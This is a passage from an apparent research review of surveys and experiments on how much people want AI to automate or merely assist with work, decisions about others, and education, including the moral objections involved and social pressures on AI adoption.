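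The high score for learning is hard to interpret, because people can't learn a language if an AI does all their practice for them. Respondents may have pictured a tutor. One wanted an AI that would adapt to their level and track their progress, and people also thought that learning needed more collaboration than most other areas. If they did picture a tutor, they were asking for augmentation even though the question was about automation.

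Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would trust different parties to do each task. Average trust was about the same for a human worker (3.41) and a human working with AI (3.43), but lower for an AI agent alone (3.02). Trust in AI alone was highest for learning (3.33) and travel (3.32) and lowest for mental health (2.49).

Trust was also the best predictor of how much people would hand over. In Wheeler and colleagues' statistical model, which took account of people's other answers, their backgrounds and the area of life, each extra point of trust in the AI went with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for that task (0.16), or expected to save money (0.07 per point). Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with wanting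 slightly less automation (0.08 per point). Concern about privacy and general attitude to AI made no detectable difference.

On these figures, a point of distrust holds people back about six times as much as a point of worry about fulfilment. This comparison may overstate the weight of performance-based objections, because trust in an AI "to complete this task for you" is not purely a belief about competence. Someone who hates the idea of a machine writing her journal may well say she does not trust it to, so the trust score may include some of the objections it seems to outweigh.

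All the participants had used AI. More than half used LLMs daily, and 62% had a positive attitude toward AI. People who avoid AI would probably hand over less, so the averages are likely higher than they would be for the American public. The ranking of the areas may apply to the public better than the averages do, though nobody has tested it on people who do not use AI.

### What "bounded autonomy" means

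Wheeler and colleagues use the term *bounded autonomy* for arrangements where AI does large parts of a task by itself while a person keeps control of the important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

They argue that a single scale from human to machine cannot describe this arrangement, because it mixes up how much of the task the AI carries out, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has the final say. Their data support separating at least the first two, because in their model, people who thought a task needed more collaboration wanted neither more nor less automation than others.

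There is less evidence that people widely prefer bounded autonomy. Everyone who wanted AI to do at least a little described how it should do the task, giving 2,156 usable answers. People asked for help or collaboration in 66% of these answers, for the AI to do the task itself in 48%, and for both in 26%. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did in only 9% of answers, though some may have taken that right for granted, since the question did not ask about it. The mix varied by task, with people asking for help or collaboration in 92% of answers about support in emotional distress and for the AI to act by itself in 77% of answers about scheduling appointments.

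Bounded autonomy preserves people's authority better than it preserves their thinking. An analyst who approves an agent's memo before it goes to the director still has the final say, but if she hasn't worked through the law herself, she has little basis for judging the memo. People who want to keep doing the thinking would have to do some of the work as well as approve the result.

### The tasks that give work its meaning

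Workers in Shao and colleagues' study were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, although the link was modest (correlation −0.28). In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how exposed such tasks are to AI. They had 202 US workers rate 171 familiar tasks on 33 questions about what makes work meaningful or pointless. They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o play workers in each occupation and extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it scored in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents.

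The tasks exposed to AI were more likely to involve new ideas, make workers happy and let them decide how to do the work. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, face-to-face contact and relationship building. This pattern is contrary to the common hope that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting work.

When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with the human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up, but the one about new ideas and creativity did not, so the evidence is stronger for happiness and freedom than for creativity. The result is also limited because exposure means only that AI could do the task or speed it up considerably. A designer whose software suggests ten layouts may enjoy choosing among them, or may feel that the software has already done the part she enjoys.

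Ranjit and colleagues also asked workers what kind of AI they wanted for these tasks, and put the same questions to 197 developers. The workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant, practical and flexible, while the developers leaned towards polite, strict, imaginative and determined ones. The gap was by far the largest for politeness, at about 1.6 points on a five-point scale in the sectors where the difference was significant. Both groups wanted AI that adapts to the user, understands the task deeply and is open to challenge.

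The developers came from an online panel, and most worked in software, data or machine-learning jobs below management level. Their answers show how people in these jobs would design such a system, which may differ from what companies decide to build.

Shao and colleagues matched AI start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large American start-up investor, to the tasks in their study, and found that 41% of the matches fell on tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Such tasks made up about 44% of the whole list (by a slightly looser cut-off than the one behind the 46.1% figure), so start-ups seem to choose tasks with almost no regard to whether workers want them automated.

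### Decisions about people

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 US adults about decisions on hiring, loans, university admission, parole and who gets a medical procedure first. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide without human supervision.

Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% of Americans said AI should not be used at all. About 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concludes that people are somewhat comfortable with a role for AI as long as it does not have the last word. For hiring, that describes about a third of Americans, but a larger group wants no AI in the decision, so a promise to keep a human in charge would not satisfy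 them.

The Rutgers researchers used an opt-in sample with quotas and weights, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but no plausible error would turn one in ten into a majority. The survey also shows that people can use AI without accepting its judgement. 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used one every day, but about three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to tell people when AI is evaluating them or making decisions about them.

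Healthcare fits the same pattern. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of a probability sample of 3,488 US adults. Americans were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks, but mostly with human oversight. More people were open to AI translating for patients than to any other task Pew listed, and the fewest were open to it deciding on insurance claims. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

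People seem to care more about whether an AI has power over someone than about how much thinking it does. Translating for a patient takes a good deal of thought, arguably more than checking a routine insurance claim against a policy. But a translator helps the patient say what she wants to say, while whoever decides the claim has power over her. People may think that AI makes unfair or inaccurate decisions, or that a person deserves to have another person decide her case, and the percentages alone don't distinguish between these reasons.

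### What the tasks people keep have in common

The mental difficulty of a task is a poor predictor of whether people want to keep it. They are willing to hand over statisticians' reports, logistics analysis and translation, all of which take skill. Contact with other people is a slightly better predictor. Ticket agents wanted to keep tracing lost bags and telling customers about changed travel plans, and emotional support came last by some distance in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. Yet tax preparers gave the highest possible score to automating the scheduling of client appointments, which also involves dealing with people. Scheduling only requires matching two calendars, however, while a traveller who has lost a suitcase may also want someone to take her side.

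Authorship explains some of the remaining preferences. Editors and graphic designers want to keep writing and designing, the parts of their jobs that express their own taste and judgement. In the experiments on credit, people who handed their writing to AI likewise felt that they owned less of it. Librarians' attachment to cataloguing is harder to explain this way, unless they also see a good catalogue as their own work. Some of these oddities are probably due to chance, because each task has so few ratings.

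Some decisions, such as parole, involve power over other people. People who want AI kept out of parole decisions are asking for a rule that binds every parole board, whereas an editor who keeps doing her own writing is protecting something of her own and would probably not mind if another editor handed that work to AI.

### Losing a job to a person or to a machine

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people generally prefer workers to lose their jobs to other people rather than to robots or software, but that they prefer the opposite when the job is their own. This is one of the few findings on the subject that is not based only on Americans. It comes from 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, and it also held among people who had recently lost a job, according to the Technical University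 of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic experiment, in which participants considered a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with new employees or with robots. Some participants judged the case as outside observers, and others imagined being one of the employees about to be replaced. Reynolds's *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (2019) reports that 67% of the observers preferred human replacements, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job.

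Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by two kinds of threat. Losing a job to another person hurts a worker's self-worth more, because people compare themselves more with other people than with machines. Losing it to a machine makes her worry more about her economic future, because her skills may be out of date everywhere. The threat to self-worth matters more to people when the job is their own than when it is someone else's.

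The difference between the two points of view means that polls can be misread. A respondent who says that machines should not replace workers may be judging as an observer and could feel differently about her own job. The result is weak evidence of whether people mind handing over the thinking, because participants compared two ways of losing the whole job and could not choose to keep it.

It also dates from 2019, before chatbots could write essays or argue a case. A copywriter who sees a chatbot produce a good slogan in seconds may be more likely to compare herself with it than a warehouse worker is with a robot arm. If so, being replaced by a machine could hurt her pride as well as her job prospects.

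## Does opposition to replacement fade as AI improves and becomes familiar?

Some opposition probably fades, but Americans as a whole did not become more favorable toward AI between 2024 and 2026, even though it improved greatly. Better technology should reduce objections about performance, such as that AI teachers make mistakes, but not objections of principle, such as that a child should learn from a person.

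Many objections could be either to how well AI performs or to replacing a human at all. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) quotes a survey participant who thought an AI primary-school teacher "would lack empathy". A better AI might satisfy him if he meant that it would handle a crying child clumsily, but not if he meant that the child needs someone who can feel for her. To tell which people mean, researchers have to ask what would change their minds.

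### Rating 940 occupations twice

In *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School examined whether opposition to automation fades as AI improves. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults rated a sample of 940 occupations, first considering current AI and then AI that does the job better than people and costs less. The share of occupations for which they supported automation rose from 30% to 58%.

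*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant saw the official titles and standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. For each one, they rated whether, "given current capabilities", AI should assist workers with the core tasks of the job, and whether it should fully automate those tasks. They then rated their support again, imagining AI that "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost. A majority of raters supported automation in 30% of occupations given current capabilities, and in 58% given the better and cheaper AI.

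The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so the result for any one occupation could easily be off by 20 points. The overall rise is far too big to be due to chance. However, participants gave their second answers knowing that only the AI had changed, and some may have felt the researchers expected their answers to change. The scenario also improved quality and cost together, so it's unclear which persuaded people.

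Friis and Riley conclude that "most resistance is contingent on perceived capability", but their figures support a weaker claim. With current AI, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. When people were told to assume that AI was better and cheaper, only about 40% of those occupations gained majority support. Support may have risen in the rest without reaching half, but they make up 42% of all occupations, and the forecast that better AI will win public support for automation fails for them.

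To find out where people object on principle, Friis and Riley built a scale of *moral repugnance*, a term economists and sociologists use for trades that many people think are wrong whatever the gains, such as the sale of organs. Participants rated seven statements about each occupation, and averaging the seven ratings gave a score from 1 to 7. One statement was that machines should never do the job, however much AI improves, and another was that the participant would feel betrayed to find AI being used in it. Friis and Riley called AI in an occupation morally repugnant if the whole 95% confidence interval of its average score was above the midpoint of 4, permissible if the whole interval was below 4, and ambivalent if the interval included 4.

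People considered about 12% of occupations off-limits to AI, however capable it was. These occupations, such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists, tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. People were content for AI to take over others, including the work of clerks, transportation planners and data entry keyers. Friis and Riley also identify "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. Fraud examiners do little caregiving, but they decide whom to accuse, and Americans also want people to make parole and hiring decisions.

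The 12% depends partly on the size of the survey. With only about 25 ratings per occupation, the confidence intervals are wide, so an occupation whose true score is a little above 4 will usually count as ambivalent. A larger survey would probably put more occupations in both the repugnant and permissible groups.

If people never favoured automating an occupation in the repugnant group, then about 30% of all occupations were neither in that group nor ones people favoured automating. People did not find AI in these jobs clearly wrong, but most still would not hand the job over to AI that was better and cheaper. Neither moral objections nor concerns about performance and cost explain this well, unless many people didn't believe the AI would be better and cheaper.

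Support for augmentation was almost universal. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports it as 94–96% of respondents, although Friis and Riley's other headline figures are shares of occupations. If this one is too, most people accept AI assistance in at least half of the occupations they consider off-limits to AI replacement. For example, they might accept software that summarises a therapist's notes, as long as the therapist still listens to the patient.

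### Where people draw the line within a job

Friis and Riley asked about whole occupations, which may hide distinctions that matter to the people who do the work. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about which tasks they used generative AI for and why. Some reasons were practical, such as inaccurate output or speed, and others were ethical, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The interviewees tended to accept AI for one task but not for a similar one. One academic would let AI find the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, explaining, "That wouldn't be my contribution." Someone in marketing accepted AI infographics but not AI pictures of products for sale, since customers need to trust what they see.

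The marketer's objection would still apply however much image quality improved. A more realistic picture of a product that nobody photographed might even mislead customers more.

Art offers a cleaner case because researchers can hold quality fixed. Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a study in which people named their favourite work of art, such as *The Starry Night* or the musical *Hamilton*, and then said how they would feel if they learned that AI had made it with no humans involved. More than 62% said they would like it less, which can't have been a complaint about quality because they had already chosen the work as their favourite. Another 32% said their feelings wouldn't change.

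### Reasons based on costs, benefits and rules

Mun and colleagues showed each of 197 people recruited through Prolific five possible uses of AI, either professional roles or personal health tools. Participants said whether somebody should develop the technology, explained why, and completed a sentence about what would change their answer. The table shows the average answers converted into the share in favour.

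| Use of AI | Said it should be developed |
|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% |
| IT support specialist | 83% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% |
| Telemarketer | 63% |
| Lawyer | 52% |
| Primary-school teacher | 38% |

Mun and colleagues sorted the explanations into two kinds of reasoning. Cost-benefit reasoning is about outcomes, as when a participant wrote that AI medical advice would give more people access to treatment. Rule-based reasoning is about the act itself, as when another wrote that "human interaction is better". OpenAI's model o1-mini did most of the sorting, after the team compared its labels with human labels on 100 examples.

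Most reasoning was cost-benefit, including 91% for IT support and 93% for the nutrition planner. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two least accepted uses. With other features of the answers held constant, people who used rule-based reasoning were about 23 percentage points less likely to approve of a use, and people who used cost-benefit reasoning were about 17 points more likely to approve.

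That pattern fits the idea that principles drive the firmest opposition, but people may also start with a dislike, such as of AI teachers, and then look for a principle that justifies it. The study can't rule this out because it compares people who reasoned differently of their own accord. Testing it would require an experiment that randomly prompts some people to list costs and benefits and others to consider what is right in itself.

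Of the answers about changing one's mind, 53% mentioned functionality, meaning how well and how fairly the system works, and 42% mentioned effects on society. For the professional roles, however, 51% mentioned society and 46% functionality. One participant would turn against AI lawyers if they put "too many human lawyers out of work". Another would turn against AI teachers if schools used them to replace human teachers and save money.

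An objection about job losses is neither performance-based nor principle-based, and it should grow as AI improves, because an excellent AI lawyer threatens more jobs than a clumsy one. It could also explain some of the cases in Friis and Riley's survey where people found nothing clearly wrong with AI doing an occupation but still refused to automate it. The "much lower cost" in their scenario could count against AI for anyone thinking of the people who now earn that money.

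Almost none of Mun and colleagues' participants said that nothing would change their mind. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which includes surveys of representative samples of Americans, reports that most opponents of particular AI applications said they would keep their view even if the AI proved beneficial. An earlier version of the paper found this disregard for risks and benefits among most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI, three of the four uses it covered. Much of the difference must come from the questions. People who have to finish the sentence "it should be developed if" will usually think of something, but they may tick "my view would not change" without much thought. The people who said they would refuse a brain enhancement at any benefit may also have answered without much thought.

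Few people in the surveys for *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* opposed AI outright, so opponents are a small group even if most of them will never change their minds. Their opposition seems to be general, since people who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others. Friis and Riley, however, found that moral objections cluster around a few occupations. Both findings can be true if a minority objects to AI almost everywhere and many more people object to AI replacing priests or childminders.

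### What happened to opinion as AI improved

AI has improved far more since 2024 than most survey participants could have expected. If most opposition had been due to AI's poor performance, and people had noticed the improvement, general unease should have fallen. Instead, Pew's measure of concern stayed flat from 2024 to 2026, and Gallup's measure of perceived harm rose in the last year of that period.

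O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *'I don't need help'*, report that more American workers are experimenting with AI in their jobs, but scepticism remains widespread. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) is weak evidence of stronger resistance. It cites an April 2026 survey by the AI vendor Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, in which 29% of employees, and 44% of Gen Z employees, admitted to sabotage. The survey's definition of sabotage included using unapproved AI tools and pasting company information into public ones, which hardly shows resistance to AI.

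These trends are evidence against the claim that people come to accept AI as it improves, but weaker evidence against Friis and Riley's narrower claim about particular jobs. Someone can become more willing to let AI process payroll while growing more worried about where AI is heading, and Pew would record only the worry. AI's improvement may have weakened some objections while strengthening the one about job losses. Many people may also not have noticed how good AI has become, especially if they last tried a chatbot two years ago.

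Friis and Riley's first set of questions allows a better test because it asks about AI with "current capabilities", so respondents don't have to imagine more capable AI. Those capabilities have advanced since 2025. If the performance account is right, repeating the survey now should find majority support for automating clearly more than 30% of occupations.

Some evidence also suggests that impressive new systems provoke moral reactions. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed headlines from a large collection of American news media from 2018 to 2024 and found that they moralised AI about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines reflect what editors choose to print, so they are an uncertain guide to the public's principles. But new products that did things people had thought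 only humans could do seem to have made the moral question more pressing.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

People who use AI daily worry about it less than people who avoid it. Mun and colleagues found that people who used generative AI more often were more accepting of both professional and personal uses. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already accept it may be more likely to use it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning people to use AI or not.

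*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers randomly encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The best tenth of each group earned a bonus. Everyone then answered questions about AI, their jobs and government policy.

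Using ChatGPT made people's attitudes to AI more positive and did not change their fear of losing their jobs. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that using AI would increase both job fears and negative attitudes to the technology. People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

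They were also more supportive of government-funded training for everyone who wants it. Haslberger and colleagues suggest the participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might lose out. On that reading, using ChatGPT for about half an hour moved people from wanting to restrict AI towards wanting to help those it displaces.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that using AI can improve attitudes. But everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, which most British people did not in the summer of 2023. Only 30% of participants used it weekly and 23% said they never used it, so many were beginners, but not people who had refused to try it. The researchers measured attitudes minutes after a single session, in which the tasks suited a chatbot and nobody's job was at stake. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last a month, or persist if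 an employer used the same tool to cut jobs.

Some of the reassurance may have come from seeing ChatGPT's limits. At the end of the survey, participants wrote what they thought mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. A statistical analysis of the answers found that the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less about job losses and slightly more about what AI could not do, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. Haslberger and colleagues doubt that people found ChatGPT disappointing, since the vast majority rated it useful. But people may have found it useful and still seen that it could not replace a person. If that reassured them, a session with a 2026 model might reassure people less.

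Moral attitudes also affect who uses AI. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, some of the survey participants later did a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People whose moral scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. The survey came first, so using AI in the task can't have produced these attitudes, though earlier experience with AI might have. The gap between daily users and non-users therefore probably exists both because using AI changes attitudes and because attitudes affect use. Familiarity will reduce opposition least among the people who object most, because they are the least likely to choose to use AI.

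Learning more about AI can even strengthen objections. Scientific American also describes an experiment in which participants judged AI-generated images after half of them had read how such a system works, including that it learns from a large collection of art and the artists' names. Those who had read this found the images just as attractive as the others did but less morally acceptable, particularly when someone stood to gain money or acclaim. Mun and colleagues similarly found that people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting, while frequent users were more accepting. Schools that teach pupils to use AI may therefore produce more favourable attitudes than schools that teach them how companies built it.

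### Can people predict how they will feel about better AI?

Friis and Riley got both the 58% and the 12% by asking people to imagine AI that outperforms anyone in a job. One objection is that nobody can imagine this reliably. The participants had never used an AI that was a better accountant than their own, let alone a better therapist, and they had a few seconds to imagine each one.

People could misjudge their future reactions in either direction. It is easy to approve of a better, cheaper machine in the abstract, but the same person may feel differently when her own pharmacy has no pharmacist. Someone else may swear that no AI will ever look after her mother, then change her mind after a patient, reliable system does it well for a year. The 58% and 12% figures are therefore poor predictors of what people will accept and what they will always refuse, respectively.

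The survey is more useful as a measure of people's present reasons. A participant who stops opposing AI clerks after reading that AI has improved, but still opposes AI clergy, objected to the clerks partly because of performance and has some other reason for objecting to the clergy. Guessing would not easily explain such differences between occupations, because everybody read the same sentence about better AI for every job.

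The emoji-counting experiment and the grading task recorded what people did rather than what they imagined. In the first, people punished workers for using an LLM that was always right, so no improvement to the AI could have removed their objection. Neither experiment involved AI doing something as important as therapy or teaching, which draw most of the principled objections.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a registered experiment with about 1,500 US adults. Participants will read about AI in roles such as a judge or an autonomous weapon, with or without human oversight, and state the smallest improvement in accuracy, equal treatment or cost that would make them accept it. A donation task with real money will test whether they act on their stated views. That should discourage careless answers, but the AI judge will still be hypothetical,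 and the experiment can't show how people would feel after years of appearing before one.

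## Why do people use AI in ways they say they oppose?

Americans are no fonder of AI than they were in 2023, but more of them use it. People also use it more once they have started. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than when they began and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

Many people use AI in the very way that worries them, including LLM users who feel they are becoming too dependent on it. But some of the apparent contradiction arises because the heaviest users and the strongest critics are often different people, and because someone who worries about AI's effect on jobs or elections may not object to using a chatbot to check spelling.

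### Four explanations

One explanation is hypocrisy. People may pretend to worry about AI because worrying sounds responsible. They also seem to under-report their use to make a better impression, at least in a university survey cited by the economist David Almog. But hiding AI use doesn't show that the worry is fake, because a student who sincerely thinks she should write her own essays has just as much reason to hide that she used a chatbot.

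Another explanation is convenience. A person can want to do her own thinking and still let AI write her essay when it's late, much as people who want to be fit skip the gym. This would also explain why many people who use LLMs feel lazy for doing so. Researchers could distinguish convenience from hypocrisy by offering people a lock that keeps them from using AI for tasks they choose. People who regret their shortcuts might accept the lock, but hypocrites would have no reason to.

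People may also believe that AI puts only others at risk. American adults see AI as a bigger risk to society than to themselves. In its survey of Claude users, Anthropic found a similar gap about jobs. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. They may be right about their juniors, but people who think AI threatens only others have little reason to change their own habits.

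The last explanation, social pressure, is that people use AI because others do and they can't risk falling behind. It has the best experimental support.

### Parents who pay for AI and would ban it

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, studied parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. For their main experiment, in spring 2025, they recruited 993 US parents through the online platform Prolific. Of these parents, 94.5% used AI tools, and the same share said their teenager did.

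The researchers offered parents a three-month Claude Pro subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. Each parent named the largest cash bonus she would give up to get it. For one parent in a hundred, the researchers then drew a bonus at random. If the amount she named was higher than the bonus, she got the subscription, and otherwise she got the cash.

Under this rule, a parent does best by naming her true price. Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to her. If she says $40 and the bonus is $35, she gets the subscription instead of $35. If she says $10 and the bonus is $15, she gets $15 instead of the subscription. The rule is not obvious. Half of the parents answered a question about it correctly, and only they could continue.

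Each parent named four prices, for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in her state used AI. The researchers promised to apply the price for whichever case was closest to the truth. On average, the price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point rise in other teenagers' use, from roughly $17 at 20% to roughly $28 at 80%.

Parents saw all four cases together, so some may have guessed that the price was supposed to rise. Since most of their teenagers already used AI, the prices reflect demand for a better version of it.

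Parents may also have taken other families' use as a sign that AI is good. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues truthfully told 674 parents that an earlier survey had found that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher figure made no reliable difference to how good parents thought Claude Pro was, or to whether they wanted AI banned. But the higher figure raised their estimates of teenagers' use by only 15 points, compared with the 60-point range in the price questions, so the check could have missed a small effect.

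The main experiment also tested a warning. All the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. A randomly chosen half also read about Bastani and colleagues' finding that high-school students' test scores fell after the students lost access to GPT. The warned parents went from expecting AI to improve students' reasoning to expecting it to do harm.

| | No warning | Warning |
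|---|---|---|
| Average price for the subscription | $22.88 | $22.52 |
| Would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI | 44% | 57% |

The warning changed what parents wanted for all students but hardly changed what they would pay for their own child. The 36-cent difference in price could easily be due to chance, and the warning is unlikely to have lowered the price by more than about $2.50.

About nine in ten of the parents who wanted a ban had a teenager who used AI. When the researchers asked these 458 parents why they allowed it, the most common reason (20%) was pressure from other students using it. One parent wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers." Other parents allowed AI only for hobbies or under supervision, or said they couldn't control what their teenager did. These last answers are consistent with wanting AI out of the classroom.

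Hypocrisy does not explain these results well. Parents earned a $1 bonus for accurately guessing how AI affects students, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Supporting a ban had no consequences for them, and a few may have done so to sound responsible.

### A class of thirty students

A parent can pay for her child to use AI and want to ban it without contradicting herself. Suppose a teacher grades the essays of 30 students by comparing them with one another. If only one student uses AI, her better grade is worth 6 points to her. If only one student doesn't use it, her worse grade leaves her 10 points worse off. If everyone does the same thing, nobody's grade changes. Any student who uses AI also loses 4 points because she learns less. Each student is therefore better off using AI whether the others all use it or none do, but the whole class would be better off if nobody used it.

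| | The other 29 write their own essays | The other 29 use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She writes her own essay | 0 | −10 |
| She uses AI | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

She does better with AI whatever the others do, since 2 is better than 0 and −4 is better than −10. The same is true of every student, so all 30 use AI and each ends up with −4, when each would have had 0 if nobody had used it. Giving up AI alone would take her from −4 to −10, but a ban would bring everyone to 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bursztyn and colleagues call their version a rat race.

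She gains 2 points by using AI when nobody else uses it and 6 when everybody does, just as the parents' prices rose with other teenagers' use. If she learns that AI does more damage than she thought, and that she loses 5 points from it, she still does better by using it. But a ban would now save her 5 points instead of 4. So a warning can increase support for a ban without changing anyone's use of AI.

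The example doesn't fully explain the parents' behaviour, though. After the warning, the student gains one point less from using AI, so she should be willing to pay a little less for it, but the parents' average price barely changed. In the formal model by Bursztyn and colleagues, skills are worth more among other skilled people, so losing one's own matters less if AI weakens everyone's abilities. That could cancel out the effect of the warning, but the researchers did not measure it.

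Their second experiment is hard to reconcile with that reason. It had 999 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, none of whom read about AI's short-term benefits. This time the warning reduced the average price by $4.22, or almost a fifth. The drop was about $2 when 20% of other teenagers used AI and about $6 when 80% did, whereas under the model the drop should be smaller when more of them use it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents are less anxious about their child falling behind when nobody has just mentioned the benefits. Warnings can evidently reduce demand, but they may have little effect on parents who also keep hearing how useful AI is.

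Some groups could escape the trap without a ban. If the student lost 7 points' worth of learning by using AI, she would not use it when nobody else did (6 − 7 = −1, which is worse than 0), but she would still use it when everybody else did (−7 is better than −10). A class that agreed to write its own essays would have no reason to break the agreement. Some parents seem to be in this position. In a smaller survey of 200 parents, most said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if no other child in the class did. They had all just read the warning and had no money at stake, so the result is only suggestive.

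The trap also depends on competition, so it can explain AI use where schools or employers compare people. It resembles the gap between the brain enhancements people would buy and the rules they want for those enhancements. It can't explain why someone asks a chatbot to write a thank-you note, which they more likely do for convenience.

### When an evaluator is watching

Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. For a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. After each choice, the worker saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

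A human-resources specialist then scored the workers, and 30% were to get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how many final answers each worker got right and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what information the specialist would have, and that the specialist was supposed to judge workers only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

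| | Use of AI hidden | Use of AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose use of AI was visible took about two seconds longer over their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the other group's results, that group's gains from AI fell to almost the same level as the visible group's.

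Almog explains the result with a simple model. A worker who only wants to be right should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects to lose credit for relying on AI, she will switch only when she is less sure than that, say, below 75%. A worker who is 80% sure will therefore switch in private but keep her own answer when someone can see. By the same logic, a worker who expects praise for using AI will follow it even when she has good reason to trust herself.

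Workers were right to expect a penalty for switching to the AI's answer. When Almog later paid some of them to pick the workers who would be most accurate, they counted three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record did not help either. In a companion study, people followed AI less when others could see it, even though their pay did not depend on what those others thought.

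The effect was modest, at about one switch in seven. Few people care deeply about labelling blurred images, and workers might hold back more, or less, in a job they are proud of. A manager who looked only at the visible choices would have underestimated how much these workers wanted the AI's help. A company that counted the parents' subscriptions would have overestimated how much they wanted AI in education.

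### How often people delegate to chatbots

AI companies publish the largest records of what people do with chatbots. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations into augmentation and automation. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations on the Claude website in January 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), and fell to 47% in the summer. Anthropic reports that it was back up to 52% in November, when automation made up 45%. It reached 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

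Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate much more. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of their use as automation. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

OpenAI uses different categories. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting anything back. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a large OpenAI study of messages up to mid-2025, in which 49% were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Of messages about work, 56% were doing. The gap between work and leisure remained in August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people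 were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. These figures leave out company accounts, where people may delegate more.

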